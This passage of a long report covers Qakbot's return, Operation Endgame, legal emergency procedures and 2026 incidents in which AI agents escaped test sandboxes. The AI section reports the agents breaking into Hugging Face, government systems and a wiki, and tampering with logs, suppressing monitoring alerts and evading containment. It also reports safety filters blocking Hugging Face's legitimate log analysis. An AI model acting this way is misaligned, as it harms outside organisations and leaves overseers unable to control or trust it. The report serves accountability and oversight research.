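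Other criminals switched to different malware. Trend Micro saw more phishing that spread Pikabot, a similar loader, in the last quarter of 2023 and thought Pikabot might be a replacement for Qakbot.

Qakbot itself reappeared in a small campaign against the hospitality industry, which Microsoft found had begun on 11 December, according to SC Media's *New QakBot phishing campaign appears, months after FBI takedown*. Dark Reading's *Fresh Qakbot Sightings Confirm Recent Takedown Was a Temporary Setback* reports that the security company Proofpoint traced the campaign's PDF files back to at least 28 November, and that another, Zscaler, identified a new 64-bit version of the malware. If a new campaign counts as a return, the takedown's effect lasted 95 to 108 days. But the campaign involved only a few emails, and nobody reported a botnet close to the old size.

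On 22 May 2025 the Justice Department unsealed charges against Rustam Gallyamov, a 48-year-old from Moscow whom it accuses of leading the group behind Qakbot. It announced the charges alongside Operation Endgame, which also targeted Qakbot. Prosecutors believe he is in Russia, according to *Russian National and Leader of Qakbot Malware Conspiracy Indicted*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2025) describes "spam bomb" attacks, which need no botnet. The group would sign an employee up for so many email subscriptions that the inbox became unusable. Someone would then pose as a technician who could fix the problem and trick the employee into running malicious code or granting access to the company's computers. Ransomware gangs could then use that access as before. The group allegedly continued these attacks until at least January 2025.

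The forfeiture complaint suggests that Gallyamov still earned a good deal after the takedown. It describes several of his earlier payments as 10% of a ransom, although some were larger. Between 23 December 2024 and 24 January 2025, victims paid four ransoms, and 70% to 100% of each went to his wallets, about 56 bitcoin in all. That is a third of the bitcoin the FBI had seized in 2023. He may have passed some of it on, and the complaint lists only examples, so we can't tell from it whether his total income rose or fell after he lost the botnet.

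## Operation Endgame, 2024 onward: repeated international action

When Qakbot reappeared in late 2023, criminals were already using Pikabot in its place. If police disable one botnet at a time, its customers can rent another. Operation Endgame tries to address this by attacking several kinds of malware at once, in repeated rounds. It is an ongoing campaign by police and prosecutors, mostly from Europe and North America, against malware that gives criminals their first access to a network. Europol, the EU's police agency, and Eurojust coordinate it.

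Most of the targets are loaders, which the agencies also call droppers. Others are infostealers, which copy passwords and other data from a computer, and remote access trojans, which let a criminal control the computer from elsewhere.

### The five phases

| Action days | Targets | Servers | Domains | Arrests | Days since the previous phase began |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27–29 May 2024 | IcedID, SystemBC, Pikabot, Smokeloader, Bumblebee, Trickbot | Over 100 | Over 2,000 | 4 | |
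| 19–22 May 2025 | Bumblebee, Latrodectus, Qakbot, DanaBot, HijackLoader, Trickbot, WarmCookie | Over 300 | 650 | None reported | 357 |
| 10–13 November 2025 | Rhadamanthys, VenomRAT, Elysium | 1,025 | 20 | 1 | 175 |
| 15–19 June 2026 | SocGholish, Amadey, StealC | 326 | 142 | None reported | 217 |
| 9–11 November 2026 | Gootloader, CastleRAT, StealC | 235 | 257 | None reported | 147 |

Europol announced the first phase of Operation Endgame in *Largest ever operation against botnets hits dropper malware ecosystem* (2024). Police arrested three suspects in Ukraine and one in Armenia, according to Fortune (2024). Eurojust's *Major operation to take down dangerous malware systems* (2024) reports that some of the suspects had helped run Emotet, and that one main suspect had earned at least €69 million in cryptocurrency by renting out infrastructure for ransomware.

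The second phase was aimed partly at groups that had succeeded the first phase's targets. Eurojust's *Coordinated action to take down the most dangerous malware variants* (2025) reports that investigators identified 37 suspects and obtained international arrest warrants for 20. In the third phase, police found login data for more than 100,000 of the victims' cryptocurrency wallets. The thieves had not yet used the data to steal any money, according to Eurojust's *Authorities continue to protect citizens from cybercriminals during major malware operation* (2025).

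In June 2026 the main target was SocGholish, which spread through fake browser updates on hacked WordPress sites. Operation Endgame's *Global cyber strike disrupts SocGholish, Amadey, and StealC malware networks* reports that Dutch police removed malware and back doors from 14,971 websites and informed the owners. The announcement doesn't identify the countries the sites were in or the legal power the police used, so it leaves open the same question as the Emotet and Qakbot removals.

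*6.4 million victim datasets secured in international operation against malware networks* (Operation Endgame) describes the latest phase. *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (Otto, 2026) refers to 6.4 million victims, but Presse Augsburg reports 6.4 million credentials from just over 40,000 victims, or about 160 each. The size of Gootloader is also uncertain, as the US Justice Department counts at least 25,000 infected computers, while German investigators speak of millions.

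### When preparation began

The agencies give three different starting dates for Endgame. In 2024 Eurojust said the investigations had been running since the Emotet takedown of January 2021. The Canadian federal police, the RCMP (2025), and Eurojust's later announcements date Endgame to 2022. Europol's statement on the second phase, reprinted in Albanian Daily News' *Operation ENDGAME Strikes Again*, refers to "the beginning of the investigation in 2024", which probably means the first public action.

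The Paris prosecutor's office opened its inquiry on 1 May 2022, the most exact start date in the announcements (Parquet de Paris, 2024). The French part of the first phase therefore took 757 days, or about 25 months, to prepare. None of the announcements gives the date of an application to a judge, so it's unclear how much of that time the courts took.

French investigators put several malware services into one case file and tried to identify the people behind each. They mapped SystemBC's servers with help from France's cybersecurity agency and traced Pikabot's administrator to Ukraine. Preparing to act against six targets probably took longer than preparing for one, but hitting them together made it harder for customers to switch to another service.

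The date was also partly a choice. Nicolas Guidoux, head of the French police's cybercrime unit, said in an interview carried by Digital Journal that police wanted to act before the Paris Olympics, which opened two months later. The Games gave the countries a common deadline, much as the researchers' plan to publish probably set a deadline in the VPNFilter case.

### Whether a standing team saved time

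The interval between phases fell from 357 days to 147, though not steadily. The shorter intervals don't necessarily mean that practice made police faster at preparing, because police can investigate several targets at once. Rhadamanthys, for example, appeared on criminal forums in 2022, so police could have started work on it before the first phase, but they have not said when they started.

StealC allows a better comparison because police acted against it twice. After the June 2026 action, its operators changed their infrastructure and restarted StealC. German police and their partners then mapped the new servers and acted on 9 November, 143 days after the June action week ended. The second preparation took less than five months, compared with 25 months before the first phase. But it was a much smaller job, because the same agencies had just studied the malware.

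Evidence from one action also helped with another. In the first phase, police seized a database of customers who had paid Smokeloader's operator to install malware on victims' computers, so investigators did not have to identify each customer separately. About ten months later, on 9 April 2025, Europol announced that five people had been detained and questioned and more servers had been taken offline.

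A French case outside Endgame suggests that action against a new target can be slow even when the countries involved already work together. In June 2024 American authorities told Paris prosecutors that some servers of SocksEscort, a proxy service for criminals, were in France. France, the United States and the Netherlands acted against it on 11 March 2026, with support from Europol and Eurojust, according to the Parquet de Paris (2026). That was about 21 months after the tip, although all three countries had been working together on Endgame throughout. One case is not conclusive, but together with StealC it suggests that investigators save more time when they already know the malware than when they have already worked together.

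A standing team also needs staff between action weeks. The RCMP's Vancouver cybercrime team assigned coders, analysts, investigators and project managers to the SocGholish case, according to the RCMP's *Global cyber strike disrupts SocGholish, Amadey, and StealC malware networks* (2026).

### Aligning the orders

Europol and Eurojust help each country's authorities to have their own seizure orders ready for the same few days, but neither agency can order the seizure of a server.

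Eurojust works with the prosecutors. Before the first phase, it held five coordination meetings and helped national authorities prepare European Investigation Orders, European Arrest Warrants and requests for mutual legal assistance. Authorities use an investigation order to ask another EU country to gather evidence, and an arrest warrant to ask it to arrest and hand over a suspect. They generally send requests for mutual legal assistance to countries outside the EU. During the action days, Eurojust ran a coordination centre where prosecutors could follow what was happening in every country.

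Problems can still come up on the day of an operation, for instance if a seized server leads to another in a country where nobody has an order yet. In November 2025 Eurojust sent an expert to deal with judicial requests on the spot. The country concerned still had to answer them, but the prosecutors who could do so were already in contact.

Before the third phase, Europol arranged calls between all the countries and an "operational sprint", a period of joint work at its headquarters in The Hague. During the action, more than 100 officers from eight countries worked in a command post there, exchanging information about suspects and seized servers. These details come from Europol's press release, reprinted by Dissent (2025), in *End of the game for cybercrime infrastructure*.

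Microsoft obtained its restraining order over Amadey and StealC, a national order, four days before the international action week started on 15 June 2026, so it had presumably waited to file until the police were nearly ready. Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026) confirms that the authorities had met beforehand to plan the week.

Prosecutors can also get permission before they need it. By the end of the first phase, they were monitoring the main suspect's transactions and had legal authority to seize his €69 million as soon as they had the chance, so they would not have to wait for a judge's decision. Foreign help can be quick too. The Paris prosecutor said Armenian authorities had made it possible to question a suspect and search his home "dans un délai très court" (in a very short time), but didn't say how many days it took.

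Police took some steps before the action weeks. Greek police arrested the main VenomRAT suspect on 3 November 2025, a week before the servers went down. In late October 2026, German and Dutch police shut down Virtualine/Omegatech, a hosting company that catered to criminals and housed a significant part of StealC's new infrastructure. StealC's operators must have noticed, but police took down 102 of its servers in November. Acting everywhere at once seems to have mattered less here than it did with Emotet.

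### What private organizations contribute

More than 30 public and private organizations support Endgame. In November 2025, Europol thanked about a dozen private partners by name, including Shadowserver and Spamhaus, but did not describe what each had done. Both monitor botnets year-round, so they can presumably tell police before an action which servers are active. That would save time, because police don't need a court order to receive information that others have already collected.

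Some companies have been a little more specific. Northwave, a Dutch security firm, says the police asked for its expertise and that it helped take down one of the botnets in May 2024. Sekoia assisted the French investigation. Microsoft counted more than 140,000 computers infected with Amadey or StealC in the first two weeks of May 2026, a count that helped show how closely the two were connected.

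The work after an action is better documented. Shadowserver, Spamhaus, Have I Been Pwned and several Dutch organizations pass on warnings to victims. Police could hardly contact all the victims themselves, since there are hundreds of thousands of them in many countries.

### The targets that came back

Nineteen names appear on the five lists of targets, and three of them (Bumblebee, Trickbot and StealC) appear twice. DanaBot, a target in May 2025, had resurfaced by the November phase, according to TechRadar's *Operation Endgame 3.0 push takes down more cybercrime servers, disrupting criminal gangs*.

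| Malware | Endgame action | Known to be back by | Longest possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bumblebee | May 2024 | May 2025 | Just under 12 months |
| DanaBot | May 2025 | November 2025 | About 6 months |
| StealC | June 2026 | November 2026 | Just under 5 months |

These are upper limits, because the malware may have returned months before anyone reported it. Trickbot is harder to interpret because its operators had shut the botnet down in early 2022, so police may have been pursuing leftover servers or the people behind them. Qakbot, which was first taken down in 2023, was added to the list in 2025.

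The other targets may still be operating, since a criminal service can carry on at a smaller scale or under another name without becoming a target again.

### Repeated disruption or arrests

The authorities don't claim that one action is enough. Catherine De Bolle, Europol's executive director, said in May 2025 that police could "strike again, even as cybercriminals retool and reorganise", as Paganini reports. Chris Lynam of the RCMP argued that police must pursue criminals and also disable the tools they rely on. Many gangs use the same loader, so taking it offline can interrupt attacks by all of them before the ransomware stage.

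Repeated action may also damage trust between criminals. TechRepublic's *Europol Leads Major Strike on Global Cybercrime Infrastructure* weighs this benefit against the likelihood that they will build new servers. To encourage distrust, the coalition has contacted the malware's customers directly and invited them to share information over Telegram. On its website, which is partly in Russian, it asks visitors who is hiding the biggest secret "this season". A customer who thinks the police have his supplier's database has reason to stop buying, but it is difficult to know how many customers have stopped.

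Critics think the operators will rebuild. Franceschi-Bicchierai (2025) makes this objection in his headline, *Police take down three cybercrime operations in latest round of 'whack-a-mole'*. After the Emotet takedown, John Fokker said that long detentions matter more than seized servers. Endgame is evidence for his view, because Eurojust says Emotet's operators created the new botnets that police attacked in 2024. The coalition also links SocGholish to Evil Corp, a Russian group it holds responsible for Zeus, the malware Microsoft went to court over in 2012.

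Pikabot also seems to support the case for arrests, since police arrested its administrator in 2024 and it has not been a target since. Bumblebee was a target again a year after French investigators questioned one of its main figures in Armenia. But IcedID hasn't been a target again either, and the announcements mention no arrest of its administrator.

Police can't arrest most of the people they want. By November 2026 Endgame had produced 47 arrest warrants, but police had announced only five arrests in its main phases, all in Ukraine, Armenia and Greece, whose authorities cooperated. American prosecutors charged members of the DanaBot group at the same time as Rustam Gallyamov, the alleged Qakbot leader, according to ITPro's *It's been a bad week for ransomware operators*. But a warrant does little against someone who stays in Russia, as prosecutors believe Gallyamov does. Police announced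 no arrests in the latest phase, though the Dutch are still investigating Gootloader's main suspect, according to Network Security Magazine's *Operation Endgame Takes Down Gootloader, CastleRAT and StealC Servers*.

The effects of arrests probably last longer, but for suspects in Russia the practical choice is between disrupting their servers and leaving them alone. Disruption also brings in money and evidence. German investigators say Endgame has secured or frozen more than €270 million since 2024. The number of attacks it has prevented is less clear, because the coalition mainly counts servers, domains and stolen passwords. The Paris prosecutor's count of complaints, which rose 30% between 2022 and 2023, would be a more useful measure if it were continued through the campaign.

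The effect of disruption also depends on how quickly police can repeat it. StealC's operators had their service running again within five months, and they could steal more passwords from then until the November action. To keep such a service offline for most of the year, police would have to find and seize its new servers within weeks.

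## The AI agent incidents of 2026: what could be stopped without a court

StealC came back because its operators moved to servers that police then had to find. In 2026, several AI companies' own AI agents got into other organizations' computers. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model works through a task in many steps, running commands or using websites on its own. These companies, by contrast, controlled the machines their agents ran on, so they could switch the agents off without asking a judge.

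Most of the known incidents happened while companies were testing or training models. To measure how well a model can hack, a company gives it a practice target in a sandbox and turns off some of the safeguards that customers' versions have. The sandbox should have no uncontrolled access to the internet, but in these incidents the agents reached real systems outside it. The cases differ in how long people took to notice, establish whose agents were responsible, stop them and tell the people affected.

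### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on hacking exercises. Some agents inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the solutions and broke in to get them. The timeline comes mainly from the incident report OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in a restricted environment reach the internet, and an OpenAI team notices at about this time |
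| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's staff to a hacking test, which they allow to continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI takes an internal service offline because agents have gained control of it |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own network |
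| 19 July, 17:37 UTC | OpenAI begins to stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more version from the same model family |

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on a Thursday, the company says it detected the intrusion "earlier this week", so probably two to five days after the break-in began. It closed the flaws, replaced the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. It also reported the attack to law enforcement, without knowing which model was behind it.

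Hugging Face's later reconstruction, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), covers about 17,600 actions and ends on 13 July at 14:14 UTC, almost six days before OpenAI's alert. Hugging Face therefore seems to have ended the break-in on its own, although the agents may have stopped because they had finished.

One non-legal obstacle to the investigation was that commercial AI providers' safety filters blocked Hugging Face's requests to analyse the attacker's logs, because the requests contained real attack commands. Hugging Face switched to a model it could run on its own machines, and says it then did in hours what would usually take days.

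OpenAI's alert about activity inside its own systems came eight days after its agents first got data out of Hugging Face's systems. The company had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of the credentials, and it recognized the account the agents had used. Once OpenAI was investigating, the two companies took about a day to trace the activity to its agents, and they had to compare evidence to do so.

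The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November, says OpenAI itself claimed that it became aware of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it. OpenAI's report instead credits the company's own alert and investigation. In both accounts, OpenAI learned of the attack days after it ended.

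OpenAI stopped the first tests five and a half hours after the alert, and in that time the agents gained control of more of its internal machines. It did not stop the research model altogether until 25 July, and it took until 29 July, ten days after the alert, to find and shut down the last known version from that family. Some of the delay may have been a choice, since OpenAI had to decide which models were too risky to keep running. Still, even a developer that owns every machine may not immediately know where all the copies are.

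On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop a hacking test, although staff had traced suspicious activity to it and knew that agents were using an internal service to exchange messages. That decision looks worse in hindsight because the break-in at Hugging Face began 14 days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several such warnings that the company missed or did not act on.

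Stopping that one test might not have been enough. OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July and repaired it, but the agents found another way out within about a day of the tests resuming. A longer pause for all the hacking tests would have been more likely to work. OpenAI could have ordered one on its own authority, though this would have delayed its research.

OpenAI also invited staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on their six days of work at OpenAI's premises. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had used an unauthorized message board, according to Greenblatt (2026), and some tried to tamper with logs. But Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the reviewers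 to look only at 7–13 July. That period excludes the June alert and the response after 19 July, so the public has to rely on OpenAI for most of the times given here.

### Incidents that took longer to come out

On 18 June, more than three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent got into Australian government systems in an incident involving Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026) says the agent accessed non-public files and wrote files to an internal server, and that Australia has opened a forensic investigation. OpenAI learned of the access in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

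Detection therefore took between 44 and 74 days, and notification between 10 and 40 more. OpenAI had told Hugging Face the same day it made the connection. The Australian case may have needed more checking, since nobody had reported a break-in to compare it with. But during those weeks the government did not know there was anything to investigate, so it could not look for damage or change passwords.

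Another group of OpenAI's agents took over an old German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on the site, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Its administrator was already deleting pages by 19 June, and the agents tried to keep some of them online. OpenAI acknowledged the episode on 5 September, at least 78 days after it began. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed it only after Reuters published the story, and that unnamed employees said they had known for weeks.

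OpenAI said it handled the two events differently because it had classified them differently. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, the company treated the Hugging Face attack as a security incident because it had affected the security of OpenAI and others, and disclosed it the next day. It regarded the wiki case as misalignment, meaning that a model had behaved in ways its developer did not intend. The distinction would have meant little to the wiki's administrator. OpenAI has since promised a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour.

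Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests. The earliest breach was in April, three to four months before the disclosure. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that one model, Mythos 5, published a harmful software package that ran on 15 systems. A few days after the disclosure, CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) reported unauthorized actions by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in security tests. Meta has said that its AI systems hacked into places they shouldn't have, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

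### Two quicker responses and a failed redirection

In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, was running an OpenAI model on a practice network when the model began using real accounts and services outside the network. The institute's monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on 28 July. According to OpenAI, the institute stopped the tests, isolated the machines and contained the activity within about an hour. It already knew whose agents they were, and it controlled the machines. It is not clear how long the activity had gone unnoticed before the alert.

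OpenAI had a similar chance on 20 September, when an agent in a training run escaped its sandbox and used an outside chatbot. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports the state's allegation that OpenAI detected this within minutes but had no automatic way to stop the run, which continued for two hours until people intervened. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that by 25 September OpenAI had announced a pause in other training and tool use for its most capable models.

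According to Le360's *OpenAI tightens AI safety controls after agents escape security test*, OpenAI's new monitoring should raise an alert within about 30 minutes of worrying activity, which would be much faster than eight days. But if California is right about 20 September, the alert was already fast enough, and the two hours passed while the company waited for someone to act on it. An automatic stop would save that time, but it would also interrupt harmless runs whenever the monitoring raised a false alarm.

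| Incident | Time to detect | Time to attribute | Time to stop | Time to notify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 8 days for OpenAI, probably 2–5 for Hugging Face | 1 day after OpenAI's alert | 5.5 hours from alert to first stop; 10 days to the last version | Same day for Hugging Face |
| Australian government | 44–74 days | Unknown | Unknown | 10–40 days after OpenAI learned of it |
| German wiki | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Public confirmation after at least 78 days |
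| Anthropic's three breaches | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Public 3–4 months after the first |
| UK AI Security Institute | Unknown | Already known | About 1 hour | Unknown |
| 20 September | Minutes (alleged) | Already known | About 2 hours (alleged) | Public by 25 September |

In another case, the agents were run by a research company, Trajectory Labs, rather than by a laboratory's own staff. The company gave them an impossible task and told them never to give up. On 20 October, about 40 of them began probing the website of Epoch AI, a research organization. According to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian blog post relaying a BleepingComputer report, the researchers moved the experiment to a local copy of the site, but some agents recognized the copy and found the real site again. When the researchers blocked direct access, the agents tried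 other routes. The account is second-hand, but it suggests why halting an agent is safer than trying to contain it.

### Whose permission it took

No one appears to have asked a court for permission to stop these agents, and the developers did not need to. A company may end a process on its own computers for any reason. The UK institute could do the same on its test machines. Hugging Face could shut intruders out of its network, and the wiki's administrator could delete the agents' posts.

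The permission that mattered was OpenAI's own, not a court's. On 27 June its on-call staff had to judge whether suspicious behaviour justified ending a test, apparently without a clear rule for agents that cooperate in unexpected ways. In its report the company promises to define which behaviour staff must escalate and who may pause or end the activity. Agreeing on this in advance should save hours or days, much as prosecutors save time by getting a seizure order before they need it.

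But each organization could act only on its own machines. Hugging Face could not have entered OpenAI's network to end the attack, even if it had known where the agents were running. OpenAI's agents had also stored files in an account at another company and run commands on a server that belonged to a cloud company's customer. Halting the agents did not remove the files or undo the effects of those commands. OpenAI dealt with the stored files through what it calls "a controlled process", and the companies involved evidently cooperated. If an owner had refused or could not be found, the problem would have been the same as with an infected router.

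On 19 July, agents from another research model found access material that earlier agents had left inside OpenAI's network and used it to regain administrator rights. Ending the earlier run had not removed that material.

None of the published incidents is known to have involved a system that its developer could no longer switch off, so they provide little evidence about how long it would take to stop an AI running on machines its developer does not control. The published cases may also be a minority. OpenAI told California that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but IBTimes UK reports that it had made only 27 of these incidents public when the state sued. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that in September OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, though many of these may be minor.

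Being able to switch agents off is also of little use if nobody notices them. The hour that the UK institute needed began with an alert, but Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) says OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

Courts and prosecutors became involved only afterwards. Fifteen states demanded information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California served a subpoena in October and sued on 16 November, 118 days after OpenAI publicly disclosed the Hugging Face incident. The state wants a court to order changes to how the company develops and tests models, and to impose penalties.

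Attorney General Rob Bonta calls the attack the predictable result of putting growth before safety, and rejects the description "rogue AI systems run amok", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). OpenAI replies that every major laboratory has faced this problem. The two positions are compatible, and no court has ruled on the claims. But the decision on 27 June to let the test continue supports Bonta on one point, because two weeks before the break-in OpenAI had investigated the alert and had the authority to act.

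### When a government has to hear about it

A developer that can stop its own agents may have little reason to contact the authorities. Three sets of rules include deadlines for contacting them, but only two were in force during these incidents.

| Place | Deadline | In force during the incidents |
|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes, since 1 January 2026 |
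| New York | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has happened | No, from 1 January 2027 |
| European Union | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Yes, since 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 |

Reports under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it results from a "catastrophic risk", which the act ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Nobody has reported either kind of harm from the Hugging Face attack. The act also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The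 attempts to tamper with logs might qualify, but a company could argue otherwise.

The state sued under its unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, which shows that prosecutors had older laws to use. The reporting duty may still have applied, because an unfair-competition claim can rest on a breach of another law.

New York's RAISE Act has the shorter deadline, but Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the act's starting date as 1 January 2027, after all the incidents described here.

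The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The accompanying code of practice allows two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. It is uncertain whether this duty covered the Hugging Face attack, because the research model that carried out most of it was never on the market. GPT-5.6 Sol was on the market, but the agents in the attack used a version with fewer safeguards.

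All these deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident or of its model's part in it. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI learned this nine days after the break-in began and went public a day later. That was within every fixed limit except possibly California's 24 hours, which apply only to an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In the Australian case, at least 44 days passed before any deadline could start. These three laws also don't require a developer to tell the victim or a foreign government, so a report to California or the EU would not by itself have warned the Australian government.

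## Legal procedures for emergencies

The reporting deadlines for AI incidents determine when a developer must inform a government, but they don't let the government access anyone's computer. Officials need a warrant, consent or another legal power for that. Several laws let them get permission faster, or act first and get it afterwards, much as ICANN can waive a registry's contract terms retroactively. But most of these laws only help officials obtain data. An investigator may learn within hours who rents a server and still need a separate order to disable it.

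### Warrants by telephone and searches without a warrant

American federal judges have been able to issue warrants by telephone since 1977. Under Rule 4.1 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, the agent sends the judge an affidavit electronically and swears to it over the phone. The judge can then sign the warrant and send it back. If the agent adds anything to the affidavit, someone must record the testimony word for word. The rule doesn't require an emergency and doesn't lower the standard of probable cause.

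The FBI applied electronically for warrants against the KV botnet and Qakbot. Such applications can take only minutes. In *Missouri v. McNeely*, a drink-driving case from 2013, Chief Justice Roberts mentioned a Kansas county where judges had signed and returned emailed warrants in under 15 minutes.

Acting without a warrant becomes harder to justify as warrants become easier to get. Under the exigent-circumstances exception, officers with probable cause may search or seize property without a warrant if waiting would probably lead to injury, the destruction of evidence or a suspect's escape. The exception has no fixed time limit, but it ends when the emergency does. In *Mincey v. Arizona* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected a four-day search of a flat after a shooting because the danger had passed.

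The FBI's best-known use of the exception against hackers also involved computers abroad. In November 2000, agents lured two Russians, Vasiliy Gorshkov and Alexey Ivanov, to Seattle with a fake job interview and recorded their passwords. The agents used the passwords to copy files from servers in Russia, then waited for a warrant before reading them. A federal judge upheld the copying in 2001, ruling that the Fourth Amendment did not protect a Russian's computers in Russia, and that in any case an accomplice might have deleted the files before the FBI could get a warrant. In 2002, Russia's security service opened a criminal case against one of the agents.

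The precedent is less useful for a cleanup because deleting malware changes someone's property, whereas copying files preserves evidence and leaves the computer as it was. In the American cleanups described earlier, the FBI had a court order, the owner's consent or both. An agency that has spent months mapping a botnet would struggle to argue that it had no time to call a judge. The exception might apply if malware were about to disable hospital equipment, but no published takedown has tested this.

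### Emergency data from providers

US law normally bars email and cloud companies from giving the government customers' messages or records without a warrant or other legal process. Under 18 U.S.C. § 2702, a provider may disclose them without legal process if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. The provider can refuse, and the law sets no deadline.

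Companies can respond to emergency requests for data very quickly. After the attack on the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo* in January 2015, the FBI passed on a French request for the contents of two email accounts. Brad Smith, then Microsoft's general counsel, said the company checked the request and delivered the emails in 45 minutes.

A botnet that only steals money doesn't meet this test, however many victims it has. But a provider may also disclose data to protect its own rights or property, which could help if its own machines are attacked. Fast disclosure is also risky, because the provider has little time to check who is asking. According to press reports in 2022, Apple and Meta had given customer details to hackers who sent forged emergency requests.

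Another law, 18 U.S.C. § 3125, covers tracing, which the FBI did under pen-register and trap-and-trace orders in the VPNFilter and Qakbot cases. In an emergency, an officer whom a senior Justice Department official or a state's chief prosecutor has designated can start tracing before a court approves it. The emergency must involve one of the following:

- immediate danger of death or serious injury;
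- organized crime;
- an immediate threat to national security;
- an ongoing attack on a protected computer, if the crime carries more than a year in prison.

Congress added the last two in 2002. A botnet attack can therefore qualify even if nobody's life is in danger.

A court must approve the tracing within 48 hours of its start. Without an order, the tracing must stop when the officer has the information sought, when the court refuses or when the 48 hours run out, whichever comes first. An officer who knowingly fails to apply in time breaks the law.

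None of the takedowns described earlier is known to have used this power. Courts often approved ordinary applications on the day they received them, so the power would mostly help at night or before the paperwork is ready. Investigators may find the next server by tracing, but this power doesn't let them block traffic.

### Emergency requests to other countries

The EU's e-Evidence Regulation has applied since 18 August 2026 in every member state except Denmark. It lets authorities in one country send an order for data directly to a provider's representative in another, without a formal request to the other government. The rules cover hosting companies, registries and registrars as well as email services. A provider normally has ten days to deliver the data, but only eight hours in an emergency.

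An emergency is an imminent threat to someone's life, physical integrity or safety. An attack on critical infrastructure counts if it would create such a threat, for example by cutting off basic supplies. A botnet that attacks a power grid might qualify, but one that only steals money from bank accounts would not.

A judge must approve an order for the contents of messages before it is sent, even in an emergency. For data that only identifies a user, police may be able to send the order first and get a prosecutor's or judge's approval within 48 hours, if national law allows this in domestic cases. If they don't get approval, they must withdraw the order and delete the data or restrict its use.

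When an order seeks message contents, the authorities in the provider's country can also object. Suppose a French judge approves an order, and a provider in Ireland and the Irish authorities both receive it at 10 a.m. on Monday. The provider must deliver the data by 6 p.m., but the Irish authorities have 96 hours, until 10 a.m. on Friday, to object to its use. So the investigators may have had days to read the messages before they learn they can't use them.

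The regulation appears too new to have a documented emergency use in a botnet case. It might have helped German police get some of the foreign server data sooner in the Emotet case, but it would not have let Dutch police enter the control servers in Russia. An order under the regulation can require a registrar to reveal who bought a domain, but police need a different order to seize the domain.

The Second Additional Protocol to the Budapest Convention, the main international treaty on cybercrime, would extend emergency cooperation beyond the EU. It applies when there is a significant and imminent risk to a person's life or safety. A country could use a 24-hour contact point to ask another country to obtain stored data from a provider, without first requesting mutual legal assistance. The protocol also provides for a faster version of that assistance, with staff available at all hours. Neither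 procedure has a deadline in hours.

The protocol opened for signature in May 2022 and needs five ratifications to take effect. Only Serbia and Japan ratified it in the first two years, so there is no record of its use in emergencies from that period. It helps countries share evidence but doesn't let one country disable a machine in another.

### The president's power over networks

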